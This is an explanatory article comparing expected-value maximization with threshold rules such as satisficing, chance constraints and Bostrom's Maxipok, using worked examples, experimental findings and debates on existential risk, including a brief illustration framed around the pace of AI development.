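# Maximizing the probability of an acceptable outcome versus maximizing expected value

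## Expected value, acceptable outcomes and the main threshold rules

The standard advice in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, is to maximize expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, add the results, and choose the option with the highest total. People who follow a threshold rule instead set an acceptability threshold, which separates acceptable outcomes from unacceptable ones, and judge options by whether, or how probably, their outcomes reach it. Threshold rules appear in oil-supply planning, investment, climate policy and the philosophy of human extinction.

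Suppose someone must choose between two programmes, Steady and Bold, whose results are scored from 0 to 100. Steady yields 60 for certain. Bold yields 100 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so it is 60 for Steady and 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70 for Bold. Someone who maximizes expected value therefore chooses Bold. Someone who maximizes the probability of scoring at least 50 chooses Steady, which is certain to reach that threshold, while Bold has a 70% chance. If the threshold rises to 65, the same rule selects Bold, because it still has a 70% chance of reaching the threshold and Steady has none.

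Only the line changed between the last two verdicts. Any line above 0 and up to 60 favours Steady, and any line above 60 and up to 100 favours Bold. How far an outcome lies above or below the line makes no difference. With the line at 50, a result of 60 counts the same as 100, and a result of 49 counts the same as 0.

### Expected utility

Maximizing plain expected value leaves no room for caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* retells a 1738 example from Daniel Bernoulli, in which a lottery ticket gives a 50% chance of 20,000 ducats and otherwise nothing, for an expected value of 10,000. A rich man might sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for the ticket, but a pauper would be foolish to, because the first few thousand ducats matter far more to a pauper than the next few thousand.

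Expected utility handles this by rescaling each outcome before taking the sum. For an act $A$ with possible outcomes $o$,

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of the outcome if one chooses $A$, and the utility function $U$ does the rescaling. The zero point and the unit of $U$ are arbitrary, so one can set the utility of 0 at 0 and the utility of 100 at 1. Bold then has an expected utility of 0.7, and everything depends on the utility of 60. A person who puts it at 0.6 is back with expected value and takes Bold. A person whose utility follows the square root of the result puts it at about 0.77 and takes Steady. Ordinary aversion to risk can therefore lead to the safe programme without any threshold.

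One argument for maximizing expected utility is based on long-run results. By the law of large numbers, a gambler who repeats the same independent bet many times will almost certainly average close to its expected value. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people choose a career or a spouse a few times at most. Many real choices are also not independent of one another, and nobody can repeat a decision that ends in extinction.

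Decision theorists mostly rest the case on axioms instead. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences among lotteries meet a few conditions chooses as though maximizing expected utility. The person must be able to compare any two lotteries, and the preferences must never run in a circle. Mixing two lotteries with the same chance of the same third prize must not reverse the preference between them. No prize can be so good or so terrible that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. Their theorem takes probabilities as given, but Leonard Savage derived those from preferences as well. If you would rather stake a prize on rain than on snow, you treat rain as more likely, and preferences that obey Savage's axioms fix exactly one set of probabilities.

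The axioms have critics. Savage's proof needs an imaginary act that brings total bliss in every state of the world, including states in which a meteor has wiped out the human race. The axioms also require a person either to prefer one of any two options or to consider them equally good. But an electrician who has never thought about becoming a singer or an astronaut may do neither with those two careers, without being irrational. Even so, any rival theory has to be defended against expected utility theory. Threshold rules can be consistent with expected utility theory, since choosing the option most likely to succeed is the same as maximizing expected utility with a utility function that has only two values.

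### Four rules that share a threshold

Writers on thresholds often conflate four different rules. The oldest use of "satisficing", which means accepting an option because it is good enough without looking for the best, concerns when to stop searching. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon described someone selling a house who considers $15,000 an acceptable price. Offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller takes the first offer of at least $15,000. Accepting $16,000 is not a mistake just because $25,000 would be better, since the seller never has both offers at once.

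Simon also worked out that the best acceptance price on any given day equals the average price the seller can expect by refusing today and setting the best acceptance price on every later day. To compute it, the seller needs nearly complete information about the probabilities of all future offers. A real seller starts high, watches what comes in and adjusts the price, without calculating probabilities. Simon added in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), that this aspiration level rises when good alternatives are plentiful and falls when they are scarce. When alternatives have several possible outcomes, the chooser in the 1955 model looks for an alternative whose outcomes are all satisfactory.

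The second rule is to maximize the probability of success by comparing all the options and choosing the one most likely to reach the threshold. In finance, the rule goes back to A. D. Roy's 1952 "safety first" criterion, under which investors choose the portfolio with the smallest probability of disaster. The journal note *Comment: "Safety First–An Expected Utility Principle"* compares it with Harry Markowitz's approach, which maximizes the investor's expected utility. Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, called a version of the rule the "P model" and proposed it as a way to study Simon's satisficing. The two are less closely related than this suggests, because Simon's seller stops at the first good offer, while someone using the P model has to estimate a probability for every option and then find the highest.

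A chance constraint is a requirement that a plan meet the threshold with at least a stated probability, for example 66%. It came out of heating oil. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, recount how Standard Oil of New Jersey needed to schedule production and storage when demand depended on the weather. Company policy was to supply everyone, but the weather could produce more demand than the company had the resources to meet. The analysts first modelled the weather as an opponent who always does its worst, and found this too pessimistic. What they wanted was a policy that would hold almost all the time. In symbols,

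$$P\big(g(x,b)\ge 0\big)\ge \alpha$$

where $x$ is the plan, $b$ stands for random quantities such as demand, $g$ is the margin by which the plan clears the threshold, and $\alpha$ is the stated probability. Many plans may pass, so the planner still needs a second objective to choose among them, such as the lowest expected cost. A planner with several conditions must also say whether each of them has to hold with probability $\alpha$ or all of them at once. The gap can be wide: five independent conditions that each hold 90% of the time hold together only 59% of the time.

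All of that assumes a known probability distribution, whereas robust satisficing is for people who lack one. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes deciding what outcome would be good enough and then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) distinguishes two ways to measure how wide that set is. A planner can count the possible futures in which the option performs acceptably, or count the probability assignments, among those the evidence leaves open, under which its expected performance is acceptable. Robust Decision Making (RDM), a method from the research organisation RAND, mostly takes the first approach. It runs candidate plans through many simulated futures to find where each one fails.

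Applied to Steady and Bold, the rules need different inputs and do not all agree:

| Rule | What the chooser must supply | Line at 50 | Line at 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon's satisficing | A threshold, and options in the order they turn up | Steady | Neither: keep searching or lower the line |
| Maximizing the probability of success | A threshold, and each option's probability of reaching it | Steady | Bold |
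| Chance constraint at 66%, then highest expected value | A threshold, a required probability, the probabilities and a second objective | Bold | Bold |
| Robust satisficing over two futures (Bold works, Bold fails) | A threshold and a list of futures | Steady | Bold |

When the line for an acceptable outcome is 50, the chance constraint gives a different result from the other rules. Both programmes meet its 66% requirement, Bold with a 70% chance, so expected value decides between them. If the requirement is raised to 80%, only Steady passes. If the line is also raised to 65, neither programme passes.

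### When the probabilities are missing

The example supplied Bold's probability of 0.7, but in a real choice someone has to estimate it. Since Frank Knight in 1921, economists have distinguished risk, where one can calculate probabilities, from uncertainty, where one cannot. *Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) uses a finer scale, which starts at determinism, the unreachable ideal of knowing everything precisely. The next level is statistical uncertainty, which probabilities describe adequately, as with measurement error. Under scenario uncertainty, analysts can say what might happen but understand the mechanisms too poorly to say how likely it is. Under recognised ignorance, even the scientific basis for writing scenarios is weak. The scale ends at total ignorance, where people do not know that they do not know.

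Marchau et al. (2019) later numbered the levels between the two extremes and gave everyday examples. Mail delivery is predictable enough for Level 1. Choosing a supermarket queue is a Level 2 problem, because one can put probabilities on how fast the lines will move. At Level 3 there is a short list of plausible futures without probabilities, and leaving an umbrella in the car in case of rain is one way to deal with it. Level 4 is deep uncertainty, which is divided into Level 4a, where analysts can still bound the future with many plausible versions of it, and Level 4b, where they know only that they do not know. Whom to marry and what profession to enter can be decisions of this sort.

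RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines uncertainty as deep when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. A group can therefore face deep uncertainty even when every member is confident, if they disagree about any of these.

Robust satisficing may avoid the need for a probability estimate, but the probability-of-success rule and the chance constraint generally do not. A planner who has no probability for Bold can compute neither its 70% chance of success nor its expected value of 70. These two rules are sometimes less sensitive to the estimate, however. Expected value favours Bold only if its probability of success is above 0.6, whereas with the threshold at 50, Steady is more likely to succeed unless Bold's probability is 1. This advantage depends on one option having a certain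 outcome, and it shrinks or disappears when both programmes are risky.

Mogensen and Thorstad quote the philosopher John Broome, whose advice on climate policy is still to make a best guess at the probabilities and maximize expected value on that basis. They think people resist this advice because they worry that such a choice is fragile. The policy that is best on one's best guess may be poor, or even catastrophic, in expectation on other probabilities that the evidence allows just as well. If 0.7 is the best guess for Bold but the evidence allows anything from 0.4 to 0.9, Bold's expected value could be as low as 40.

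### A standard of right choice or a way of choosing

Moral philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which specifies what makes a choice right, from a decision procedure, which is the method a person uses to choose. A doctor may believe that the right treatment is the one with the best expected result and still save more patients by following a checklist. A threshold rule can be proposed as either a criterion or a procedure, so two people who recommend the same rule may mean different things by it.

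Simon described work on satisficing as theory about how to decide rather than what to decide, and gave an example from factory planning. A company wants to smooth its production when demand is uncertain, but the full problem is too hard to compute. If the analysts assume that all costs are quadratic, the best rule is easy to find and requires only the expected value of future sales. That rule is optimal in the simplified model but at best satisfactory in the factory, so maximizing expected value can itself be a good-enough procedure.

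The philosopher Michael Slote used the word "satisficing" for a standard of right choice. On his view, it can be right to sell a house for a large sum because that sum is already good enough, even when a higher price is available at no extra effort.

The objections to a threshold rule depend on whether it is meant as a decision procedure or as part of the standard. A procedure is judged by its results. Mogensen and Thorstad argue that hardly any record of results exists for policies whose effects play out over very long periods, so they assess robust satisficing mainly as a norm that has to be plausible in its own right. If the threshold is part of the standard, the objection is about value, and the question is whether a result of 100 really is no better than a result of 60.

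### Why the choice of rule matters for AI risk

Mogensen and Thorstad list artificial intelligence alongside nuclear weapons, climate change and biotechnology among the threats whose handling could shape civilization for hundreds or thousands of years. People who work on AI risk disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and about how much a good outcome would be worth, which depends partly on how long civilization might last and how much future lives count.

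Let Steady stand for a slow and cautious way of developing advanced AI, and Bold for a fast one that ends either very well or in disaster. One analyst accepts the original numbers and prefers Bold, 70 to 60. A second thinks Bold has only an even chance of ending well, which makes it worth 50, and prefers Steady. A third agrees about the even chance but values the good outcome at 1,000 instead of 100, because it opens up a long and flourishing future. This analyst values Bold at 500 and thinks caution is a terrible waste. If all three agree to maximize the probability of reaching 50, they all choose Steady, and their disagreement over 100 or 1,000 no longer affects the decision. If they agree on a threshold of 65 instead, they all choose Bold.

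Proponents of threshold rules now disagree about where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable outcomes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom draws it at existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. His rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids such a catastrophe.

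## When a threshold rule is the same as maximizing expected utility

The two-valued utility function behind the probability-of-success rule is the same whether the line sits at existential catastrophe or at a score of 50. It gives every outcome at or above the threshold $t$ a utility of 1, and every outcome below it a utility of 0. For an option with uncertain outcome $X$,

$$E[u(X)] = 1\cdot P(X\ge t) + 0\cdot P(X<t) = P(X\ge t)$$

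so the option with the highest expected utility is also the one most likely to succeed. Any other two numbers would do, as long as success gets the higher one. On a graph this utility function is flat, rises vertically at $t$, and is flat again, which is why people call it a step utility. When executives give a manager a fixed performance target, Abbas and Matheson, in *Utility - Probability Duality*, point out, they are in effect asking the manager to act on a step utility.

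The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow a threshold rule because they do not require a utility function to be continuous or to curve in any particular way, as Alaoui and Penta (2022) note in *Attitudes Towards Success and Failure*. Someone who maximizes the probability of success is therefore coherent, though they may still be wrong about what matters.

### When the target is uncertain

Few people know their exact threshold. In *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, Bordley and LiCalzi (2000) contrast a government contractor, who often has exact specifications to meet, with a commercial firm, which has to guess what its customers require. Many people want to be successful in life without knowing what mix of money, leisure and culture would count as success. Bordley and LiCalzi therefore replace the fixed threshold with an uncertain target $T$, and the chooser picks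 the option whose outcome is most likely to reach it.

This turns out to cover far more than step utilities. Suppose that the outcome and the target are independent, so that learning one tells you nothing about the other. To succeed with a particular outcome $x$, the option has to yield $x$ and the target has to be at or below $x$. Independence lets us multiply those two probabilities, and adding over all the possible outcomes gives

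$$P(X\ge T)=\sum_x P(X=x)\,P(T\le x)$$

Now define $u(x)=P(T\le x)$, the probability that $x$ is good enough. The right-hand side becomes $\sum_x P(X=x)\,u(x)$, which is the expected utility of $X$.

The converse also holds for any finite list of outcomes and any utility function $u$ that never falls as outcomes improve. If we rescale $u$ to run from 0 to 1 and draw a number $r$ uniformly from that range, we can set the target as the lowest outcome whose utility is at least $r$. The probability that the target is at or below $x$ is then $u(x)$, so maximizing expected utility is equivalent to maximizing the probability of meeting this uncertain target.

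Karl Borch developed a closely related approach in a 1968 paper on decision rules that depend on the probability of ruin. Erio Castagnoli and Marco LiCalzi proved the equivalence in 1996 for von Neumann and Morgenstern's setting, where the probabilities are given. Bordley and LiCalzi then proved it for Savage's setting, where the probabilities come from preferences. Savage's theorem shows that a person who obeys the axioms ranks acts by the probability-weighted sum of some bounded function $U$. This function can be interpreted as a utility or, equally well, as the probability distribution of a target. The target-based rule therefore satisfies Savage's axioms too, and nobody could tell from a person's choices which rule they were following. LiCalzi (1999) concludes in *A Language for the Construction of Preferences under Uncertainty* that neither procedure is more rational than the other or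 closer to observed behaviour.

The result is less strange given how analysts measure utility. They ask what chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, would be as attractive as getting $x$ for certain. If the answer is 80%, the utility of $x$ is 0.8, so utility is already defined as a probability. Abbas and Matheson accept this but don't treat the target as real, because they want to keep beliefs about events separate from preferences over results. The difference matters somewhat in practice. If the target is a fact about the world, such as what customers will accept, research can narrow it down, but a person can't learn from a customer survey how much they themselves care about 60 compared with 100.

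### Steady and Bold again

The theorem makes it simple to compare Steady's certain 60 with Bold's 70% chance of 100 and 30% chance of 0. Bold meets any target on the scale above 0 exactly when it scores 100, so its chance of success is 0.70 whatever one believes about the target. Steady's chance of success is the probability that the target is 60 or lower.

| Belief about the target | Steady's chance | Bold's chance | Choice |
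|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50 | 1.00 | 0.70 | Steady |
| Exactly 65 | 0.00 | 0.70 | Bold |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 100 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Bold |
| Probably low: a 50% chance of 25 or less (square-root utility) | 0.77 | 0.70 | Steady |
| Most likely 50, tapering evenly to 0 and 100 | 0.68 | 0.70 | Bold |

If every target on the scale is equally likely, the probability that the target is at or below $x$ is $x/100$, so maximizing the chance of meeting the target ranks options the same way as expected value. If low targets are more likely than high ones, utility rises quickly at first and then levels off, which is ordinary risk aversion. If the target's probability distribution has a single peak, the utility function is S-shaped, like the one in prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose. In that theory, people are cautious about gains and willing to gamble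 over losses. LiCalzi identifies the peak with the reference point that separates gains from losses.

Suppose two people agree about the probabilities, but one maximizes expected value and the other maximizes the chance of scoring at least 50. Both are maximizing expected utility, but they disagree about whether $u$ rises steadily across the scale or all at once at 50.

A group that disagrees about the threshold can use the same method, but its members must decide whether they are estimating one shared target or each have their own requirement. Bordley and LiCalzi imagine three executives who put the firm's minimum acceptable pre-tax profit at 8–12%, 9–11% and 10–14%. If each spreads the probability evenly over their range, they give an 11% profit a 75%, 100% and 25% chance of being enough, respectively. If they are estimating a shared target, they can argue about the evidence and perhaps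 average their answers, which gives 67%. But if their requirements are separate and independent, an 11% profit has only a 19% chance of satisfying all three, though it is certain to satisfy at least one. The group then needs a principle of fairness, which more evidence about the firm will not provide.

### Where the equivalence stops

The proof requires the target to be independent of the outcome. Bordley and LiCalzi discuss an investor who needs a higher return when inflation is high. For example, the investor might need 10% under high inflation and 4% under low inflation, with each equally likely. A portfolio that returns 10% when inflation is high and 4% when it is low always succeeds. A second portfolio that returns 4% when inflation is high and 10% when it is low succeeds half the time. Both have an even chance of returning 10% or 4%, so every utility function over returns gives them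 the same expected utility, but the first is clearly better for this investor. The target-based rule ranks the first portfolio higher, so it is the more general rule. Changing the units, here by measuring returns after inflation, can sometimes restore independence. Otherwise the investor needs a separate target or utility function for each state of the world.

Utility also has to be bounded. A function that grows without limit cannot be rescaled to run from 0 to 1 without changing its shape, so it cannot be the distribution of a target. Expected value meets this condition only when the outcomes have upper and lower limits, because a target cannot be spread evenly over a scale with no end. If the scale for Steady and Bold ran to 1,000, an evenly spread target would give them success probabilities of 0.06 and 0.07, with the same ranking as before.

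The last condition is that outcomes differ in only one respect, such as money. *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* (Tsetlin and Winkler, 2006) shows that with several attributes, the translation works for some well-known classes of utility function and fails for others. It can fail when attributes are substitutes, as when a village can draw water from either a well or a river. Suppose the utility is 0 if both are dry, 0.9 if only one flows and 1 if both do. If these utilities were the probabilities of meeting a pair of uncertain targets, one for each source, the probability that both sources have to flow would be 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0 = −0.8, which is impossible.

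A looser approach considers only which targets an outcome meets and gives each combination its own score. It works for the village, and Tsetlin and Winkler find that it generally requires less caution, but it does not fit every utility function either. Bordley and LiCalzi sketch something similar for a house buyer who considers a house worth having if it has a reasonable price, or if it has both a good location and adequate facilities. People who set several targets at once therefore have to specify how the targets combine.

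### Lines in the world and lines on paper

The shape of $u$ depends on whether the chooser faces a sharp threshold, and some do. A small bird might need to find 50 units of food before dark to survive a winter night, so that 49 units would be as bad as 0, at least for that night. One patch reliably yields 40 units. Another yields 60 or nothing with equal chance, an average of 30. The reliable patch has the higher expected value, but the bird would certainly die if it chose that patch, so it does better to gamble on the other. If it needed only 35 units, the reliable patch would be the right choice.

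Insolvency can look similar, depending on who is choosing. Suppose a firm has 40 in cash and owes 50 tomorrow. Its manager, who will lose the job if the firm fails, has found a gamble with a 10% chance of turning the cash into 60 and a 90% chance of losing it all. The gamble is attractive to the manager because 40 and 0 both mean failure. The creditors would recover 40 if the firm stopped now, but only 5 on average if it gambled. Alaoui and Penta mention the phrase "gambling for survival", familiar from political science, for such conduct. The manager's utility does have a step at 50, but a regulator who adopted the same utility function would be ignoring the creditors' losses.

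In many other cases, utility doesn't jump at the threshold for anyone. If the scores of Steady and Bold are the numbers of patients cured, curing the sixty-first patient matters as much as curing the fiftieth. The threshold of 50 is then arbitrary, though it may be a target in a grant application. Maximizing the chance of reaching it would treat the cure of the fiftieth patient as the whole value of the programme.

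Organizations nevertheless routinely set fixed targets. Abbas and Matheson observe that a manager with such a target often makes choices that do not maximize the executives' expected utility. To avoid this, they set a separate target for each risky option, equal to the amount that the option's result has probability $E[u(X)]$ of exceeding, where $u$ is the executives' utility function. They call this amount the aspiration equivalent. In their example, the option pays between \$0 and \$200, with \$100 the most likely result, and the executives are quite risk-averse. The expected utility is about 0.90, so the target is about \$45, which the option has a 90% chance of beating. A manager who chooses the option most likely to beat its own target therefore chooses the one with the highest expected utility.

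Every option has a different target, and someone has to know the executives' utility function to compute it. The method helps with delegation and gives executives who think in targets a familiar number to work with, but they still have to decide what they value.

### Free improvements and long shots

If the threshold doesn't mark a real jump in value, the rule ignores improvements that stay on one side of it, whether above or below. With the threshold at 50, a programme certain to score 90 counts as no better than Steady, which scores 60, so the rule permits either choice even if they cost the same. Slote would accept this verdict, since he thinks a seller may turn down a higher price that takes no extra effort, but to most people it looks like a mistake.

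The obvious repair is to choose the option with the highest expected value among those most likely to succeed. This tie-breaker settles the choice between 90 and 60, but it helps only when the probabilities of success are exactly equal. A programme with a 99% chance of scoring 100 and a 1% chance of scoring 0 has an expected value of 99, but the rule still picks Steady, giving up 39 expected points to avoid a 1% chance of failure. The tie-breaker also makes the rule incompatible with expected utility theory. Someone who uses it prefers a certain 90 to a certain 60, but would refuse to swap the 60 for any gamble between 90 and 0, even if the chance of 0 were one in a billion. These preferences violate one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

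The rule favors long shots when the safe option falls short of the threshold. Suppose the threshold rises to 65 and the options are a certain 60 or a 10% chance of 66, with 0 otherwise. The gamble has an expected value of only 6.6, but the rule selects it because 60 has no chance of reaching 65. It would select the gamble even if the chance of 66 were one in a thousand. This is the right choice for the winter bird, which starves if it falls short, but the wrong one for a hospital that hoped to cure 65 patients, because curing 60 is still far better than curing none.

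There is evidence that people respond to targets like this. Lopes and Schneider, in *Risk Preference and Aspiration Level*, asked 89 people to rank six lotteries. Under a low target, everyone who averaged at least \$80 on three of their preferred lotteries won \$2. Under a high target, only the two people with the largest winnings got a prize, \$15 or \$5. Just over half the participants became more cautious under the low target and sought risk under the high one.

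Aristidou, Giga and colleagues (2025), in *Aspirational utility and investment behavior*, varied the distance to the threshold more directly. They offered students securities with the same average payoff and variance, and promised to donate to a charity of the student's choice if the winnings passed the threshold. More students wanted a high chance of a small gain when the threshold was close, and demand shifted towards a small chance of a large gain when it was far off but reachable. The strength of the reaction varied considerably among students, perhaps because some cared more about the donation than others.

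Uncertainty about the target can be enough to remove the long-shot problem. Suppose that instead of being exactly 65, the target is equally likely to be anywhere from 55 to 75. The certain 60 then has a 25% chance of being good enough, while the gamble's chance is 0.1 × 0.55, or 5.5%. If the target ranges only from 60 to 70, however, the certain 60 still never succeeds and the rule still picks the gamble, so the range has to extend far enough down to give the safe option some chance of success.

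### A jump on top of ordinary utility

Another repair keeps the line exactly where it is and reduces its importance. Diecidue and van de Ven (2008), in *Aspiration level, probability of success and failure, and expected utility*, start with ordinary expected utility and add separate weights for the overall probabilities of success and failure:

$$V(X)=\sum_i p_i\,v(x_i)+\mu^{+}P(\text{success})-\mu^{-}P(\text{failure})$$

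Here $v$ is an ordinary utility function, $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $x_i$, and neither weight is negative. If every outcome counts as one or the other, the probability of failure is 1 minus the probability of success, and the formula reduces to

$$V(X)=E[v(X)]+J\cdot P(\text{success})-\mu^{-},\qquad J=\mu^{+}+\mu^{-}$$

The last term is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The other terms give the expected utility for a utility function that follows $v$ and jumps by $J$ at the threshold, so the model satisfies the axioms.

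$J$ is the value of crossing the threshold, measured in the same units as $v$. Let $v$ be the score itself, so that $J$ is in points. With the threshold at 50, Steady is worth $60+J$ and Bold $70+0.7J$, so Steady wins if $J$ is more than about 33. A certain 90 now beats a certain 60 whatever the size of $J$. For Steady to beat the programme with a 99% chance of 100, $J$ would have to exceed 3,900. If the threshold is instead between 60 and 66, the 10% chance of 66 beats a certain 60 only if $J$ exceeds 534, more than five times the whole scale. At $J=0$ the model is expected value, and as $J$ grows it approaches the probability-of-success rule with expected value as the tie-breaker. We can therefore ask anyone who defends a sharp threshold how large they think $J$ is.

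In *An aspirational perspective on the negative risk-return relationship*, Bakó and Neszveda (2024) add a fixed penalty for missing the threshold. The penalty is the same however large the shortfall, although a larger shortfall still brings the ordinary loss of utility. Their investors are risk-averse whenever all the possible results lie on the same side of the threshold. The fixed penalty makes utility jump at the threshold. In prospect theory, losses weigh more than equal gains, and the extra weight grows with the size of the loss, so the graph has a kink at the reference point, where the slope changes suddenly, instead of a jump. Bakó and Neszveda cite research on marathon runners, who tend to focus on a goal and care little about how much they miss it by.

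Alaoui and Penta found a way to tell a kink in a person's utility function from a jump by observing their behaviour. They define two attitudes, and a person with either one gambles when failure is likely and is cautious when success is likely. A person with "failure avoidance" will gamble to escape any given shortfall near the threshold, however small the margin of success they could reach. A person with "success attachment" will gamble to reach any given success near the threshold, however small the shortfall they would avoid. A kink like the one in prospect theory produces only failure avoidance. Someone can have both attitudes only if their utility function jumps at the threshold.

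Researchers who apply the jump model often place the jump at zero, the line between losing and winning money. Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven (2015), in *No aspiration to win?*, tested for a jump there in two experiments. If it exists, moving an outcome from just below zero to just above it should noticeably increase how much people value a lottery. They used simple and complex lotteries, with round and non-round probabilities, and found no support for a jump at zero in either kind. Their aggregate results fit prospect theory. These results would also fit a population in which each person has a jump at a different place, because averaging many steps at scattered points gives a smooth curve, just as an uncertain target produces a smooth utility function.

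Zeisberger (2022), in *Do people care about loss probabilities?*, did find that people give special attention to the chance of losing. Diecidue and colleagues had measured the certain amount that people valued as much as a lottery, whereas Zeisberger had them choose between lotteries, divide money among them or decide how much to invest, which may explain some of the difference in results. In the main task of the first experiment, 141 students chose between two lotteries, each with four equally likely results in euros. One paid −45, 0.50, 1 or 52, and the other −40, −1, −0.50 or 56. The second has the higher average, 3.63 against 2.13, and a slightly smaller spread, but it loses money 75% of the time instead of 25%. Across the choice tasks, participants tended to prefer the lower chance of losing, and Zeisberger suggests that the value function has a jump at zero. For someone who otherwise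 maximizes expected value, a jump of more than 3 euros would be enough to reverse the choice between these two lotteries.

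## Maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe

Bostrom (2002) first proposed Maxipok in *Existential Risks*, as a rule for people acting out of concern for humankind as a whole, and called any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe "okay". The jump in value from a catastrophe to an okay outcome is far larger than the jump from losing to winning a few euros, because it separates no future worth having from a human future that could last a billion years. Maxipok is a probability-of-success rule, although Bostrom also described it as a kind of satisficing rule. Its followers compare all the options, whereas a satisficer would stop at the first one that looks safe enough.

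Bostrom presented maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe only as a rule of thumb. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) repeated that it is "at best" a rule of thumb, since preventing catastrophe is not the only moral aim. He wanted a rule that would help people set priorities, because he thought unrestricted altruism was scarce and people wasted it on projects that feel good.

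Bostrom also distinguished Maxipok from maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Nobody can eliminate existential risk entirely, because a vacuum collapse that began in a remote galaxy could in principle destroy the Earth at any moment. The worst case is therefore extinction whatever anyone does, so a follower of maximin should choose whatever is best assuming that extinction is near, which Bostrom says means we should all start partying.

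### The argument from the size of the future

Bostrom arrives at the rule through expected value. In his 2013 paper, he assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it is lived. If a billion people can live on Earth at any time for another billion years, there could be at least $10^{16}$ more lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point, or $10^{-8}$, would then be worth a hundred million lives ($10^{16}\times 10^{-8}=10^{8}$). If civilization spreads through space and future minds run on computers, his estimate of the number of possible lives rises to $10^{52}$.

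He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much larger, because only the second would destroy the rest of human history.

Suppose the future is worth $K$ if humanity avoids existential catastrophe and nothing if it doesn't. The expected value of an action is then $P\times K$, where $P$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe. If no action changes $K$ by much, the action with the highest $P$ also has the highest expected value. Bostrom can therefore accept that some okay outcomes are better than others, which someone with a step utility would deny, as long as people can do little about the differences.

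The large numbers aren't evidence for that last condition. They show that $K$ is enormous, but a 1% improvement in a future of $10^{16}$ lives is also enormous, worth as much as $10^{14}$ lives. Most of the debate over Maxipok is about whether anyone can make such improvements.

### Which outcomes count as okay

Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes three kinds of disaster besides early extinction. Humanity may survive but never reach technological maturity, meaning roughly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. It may reach maturity in a dismal form that nobody can repair. Or it may reach maturity with good prospects and ruin them later. "Humanity" here means intelligent life that originated on Earth, so it includes descendants who no longer belong to our species.

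An event short of extinction is an existential catastrophe only if it causes a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, so the threshold depends on what counts as "drastic". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, suggests defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Greaves writes that a large fraction might be 90%, but that 50% would also be reasonable.

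On either reading, a change that permanently destroys 45% of the future's value still leaves an okay outcome. A strict follower of Maxipok would accept that loss to reduce extinction risk by any amount. Lowering the threshold for catastrophe to a 5% loss brings back the long-shot problem, because the same person would then prefer a 50% chance of extinction to a certain 5% loss.

People also need to estimate expected value to decide which outcomes are okay. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, though there is about a 1% chance that someone will overthrow it. If "potential" means the value of the best future still open to humanity, humanity has lost none, because the best possible future can still happen. Greaves nevertheless considers the takeover a catastrophe, because it makes very good futures much less likely and very bad ones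 much more likely, and concludes that "potential" has to be understood in terms of expected value. Anyone who adopts Maxipok to avoid estimating what different futures are worth therefore still needs rough estimates of that kind.

Requiring the loss to be permanent also excludes some temporary catastrophes that could reduce expected value as much as extinction would. In another of Greaves's cases, a sadist creates more people this century than would otherwise ever live after 2200 and tortures them all, after which life returns to normal. Bostrom's definition excludes this case because humanity's prospects recover. Greaves calls the case unrealistic and thinks there may be good reason to exclude it, so that the concept stays focused on the dangers people worry about.

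### Two ways to improve the future

Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, objected that Bostrom's argument supports a broader aim than reducing existential risk. Beckstead called any lasting shift in how the future unfolds a trajectory change. Preventing an existential catastrophe is an extreme example. In a smaller one, the framers of the US Constitution could easily have written a different document, and theirs has become hard to change. Although extinction is obviously worse than a social norm that makes the future a millionth less good, people choosing what to work on also have to consider how hard each problem is to solve and how much effort others already devote to it.

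MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, turned the objection into a formula. Let $b$ be a baseline in which someone wastes the time or money they control, and let $x$ be an action they could take instead. $P_x$ and $P_b$ are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe in the two cases, and $K_x$ and $K_b$ are the expected values of the future if humanity does avoid it. With the value of a catastrophe set at zero, the gain from the action is $P_xK_x-P_bK_b$. Subtracting and adding $P_xK_b$ splits this into two parts:

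$$\Delta EV_x=(P_x-P_b)K_b+P_x(K_x-K_b)$$

MacAskill and Assadi call the first part the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe. Under maxipok, only existential impact counts.

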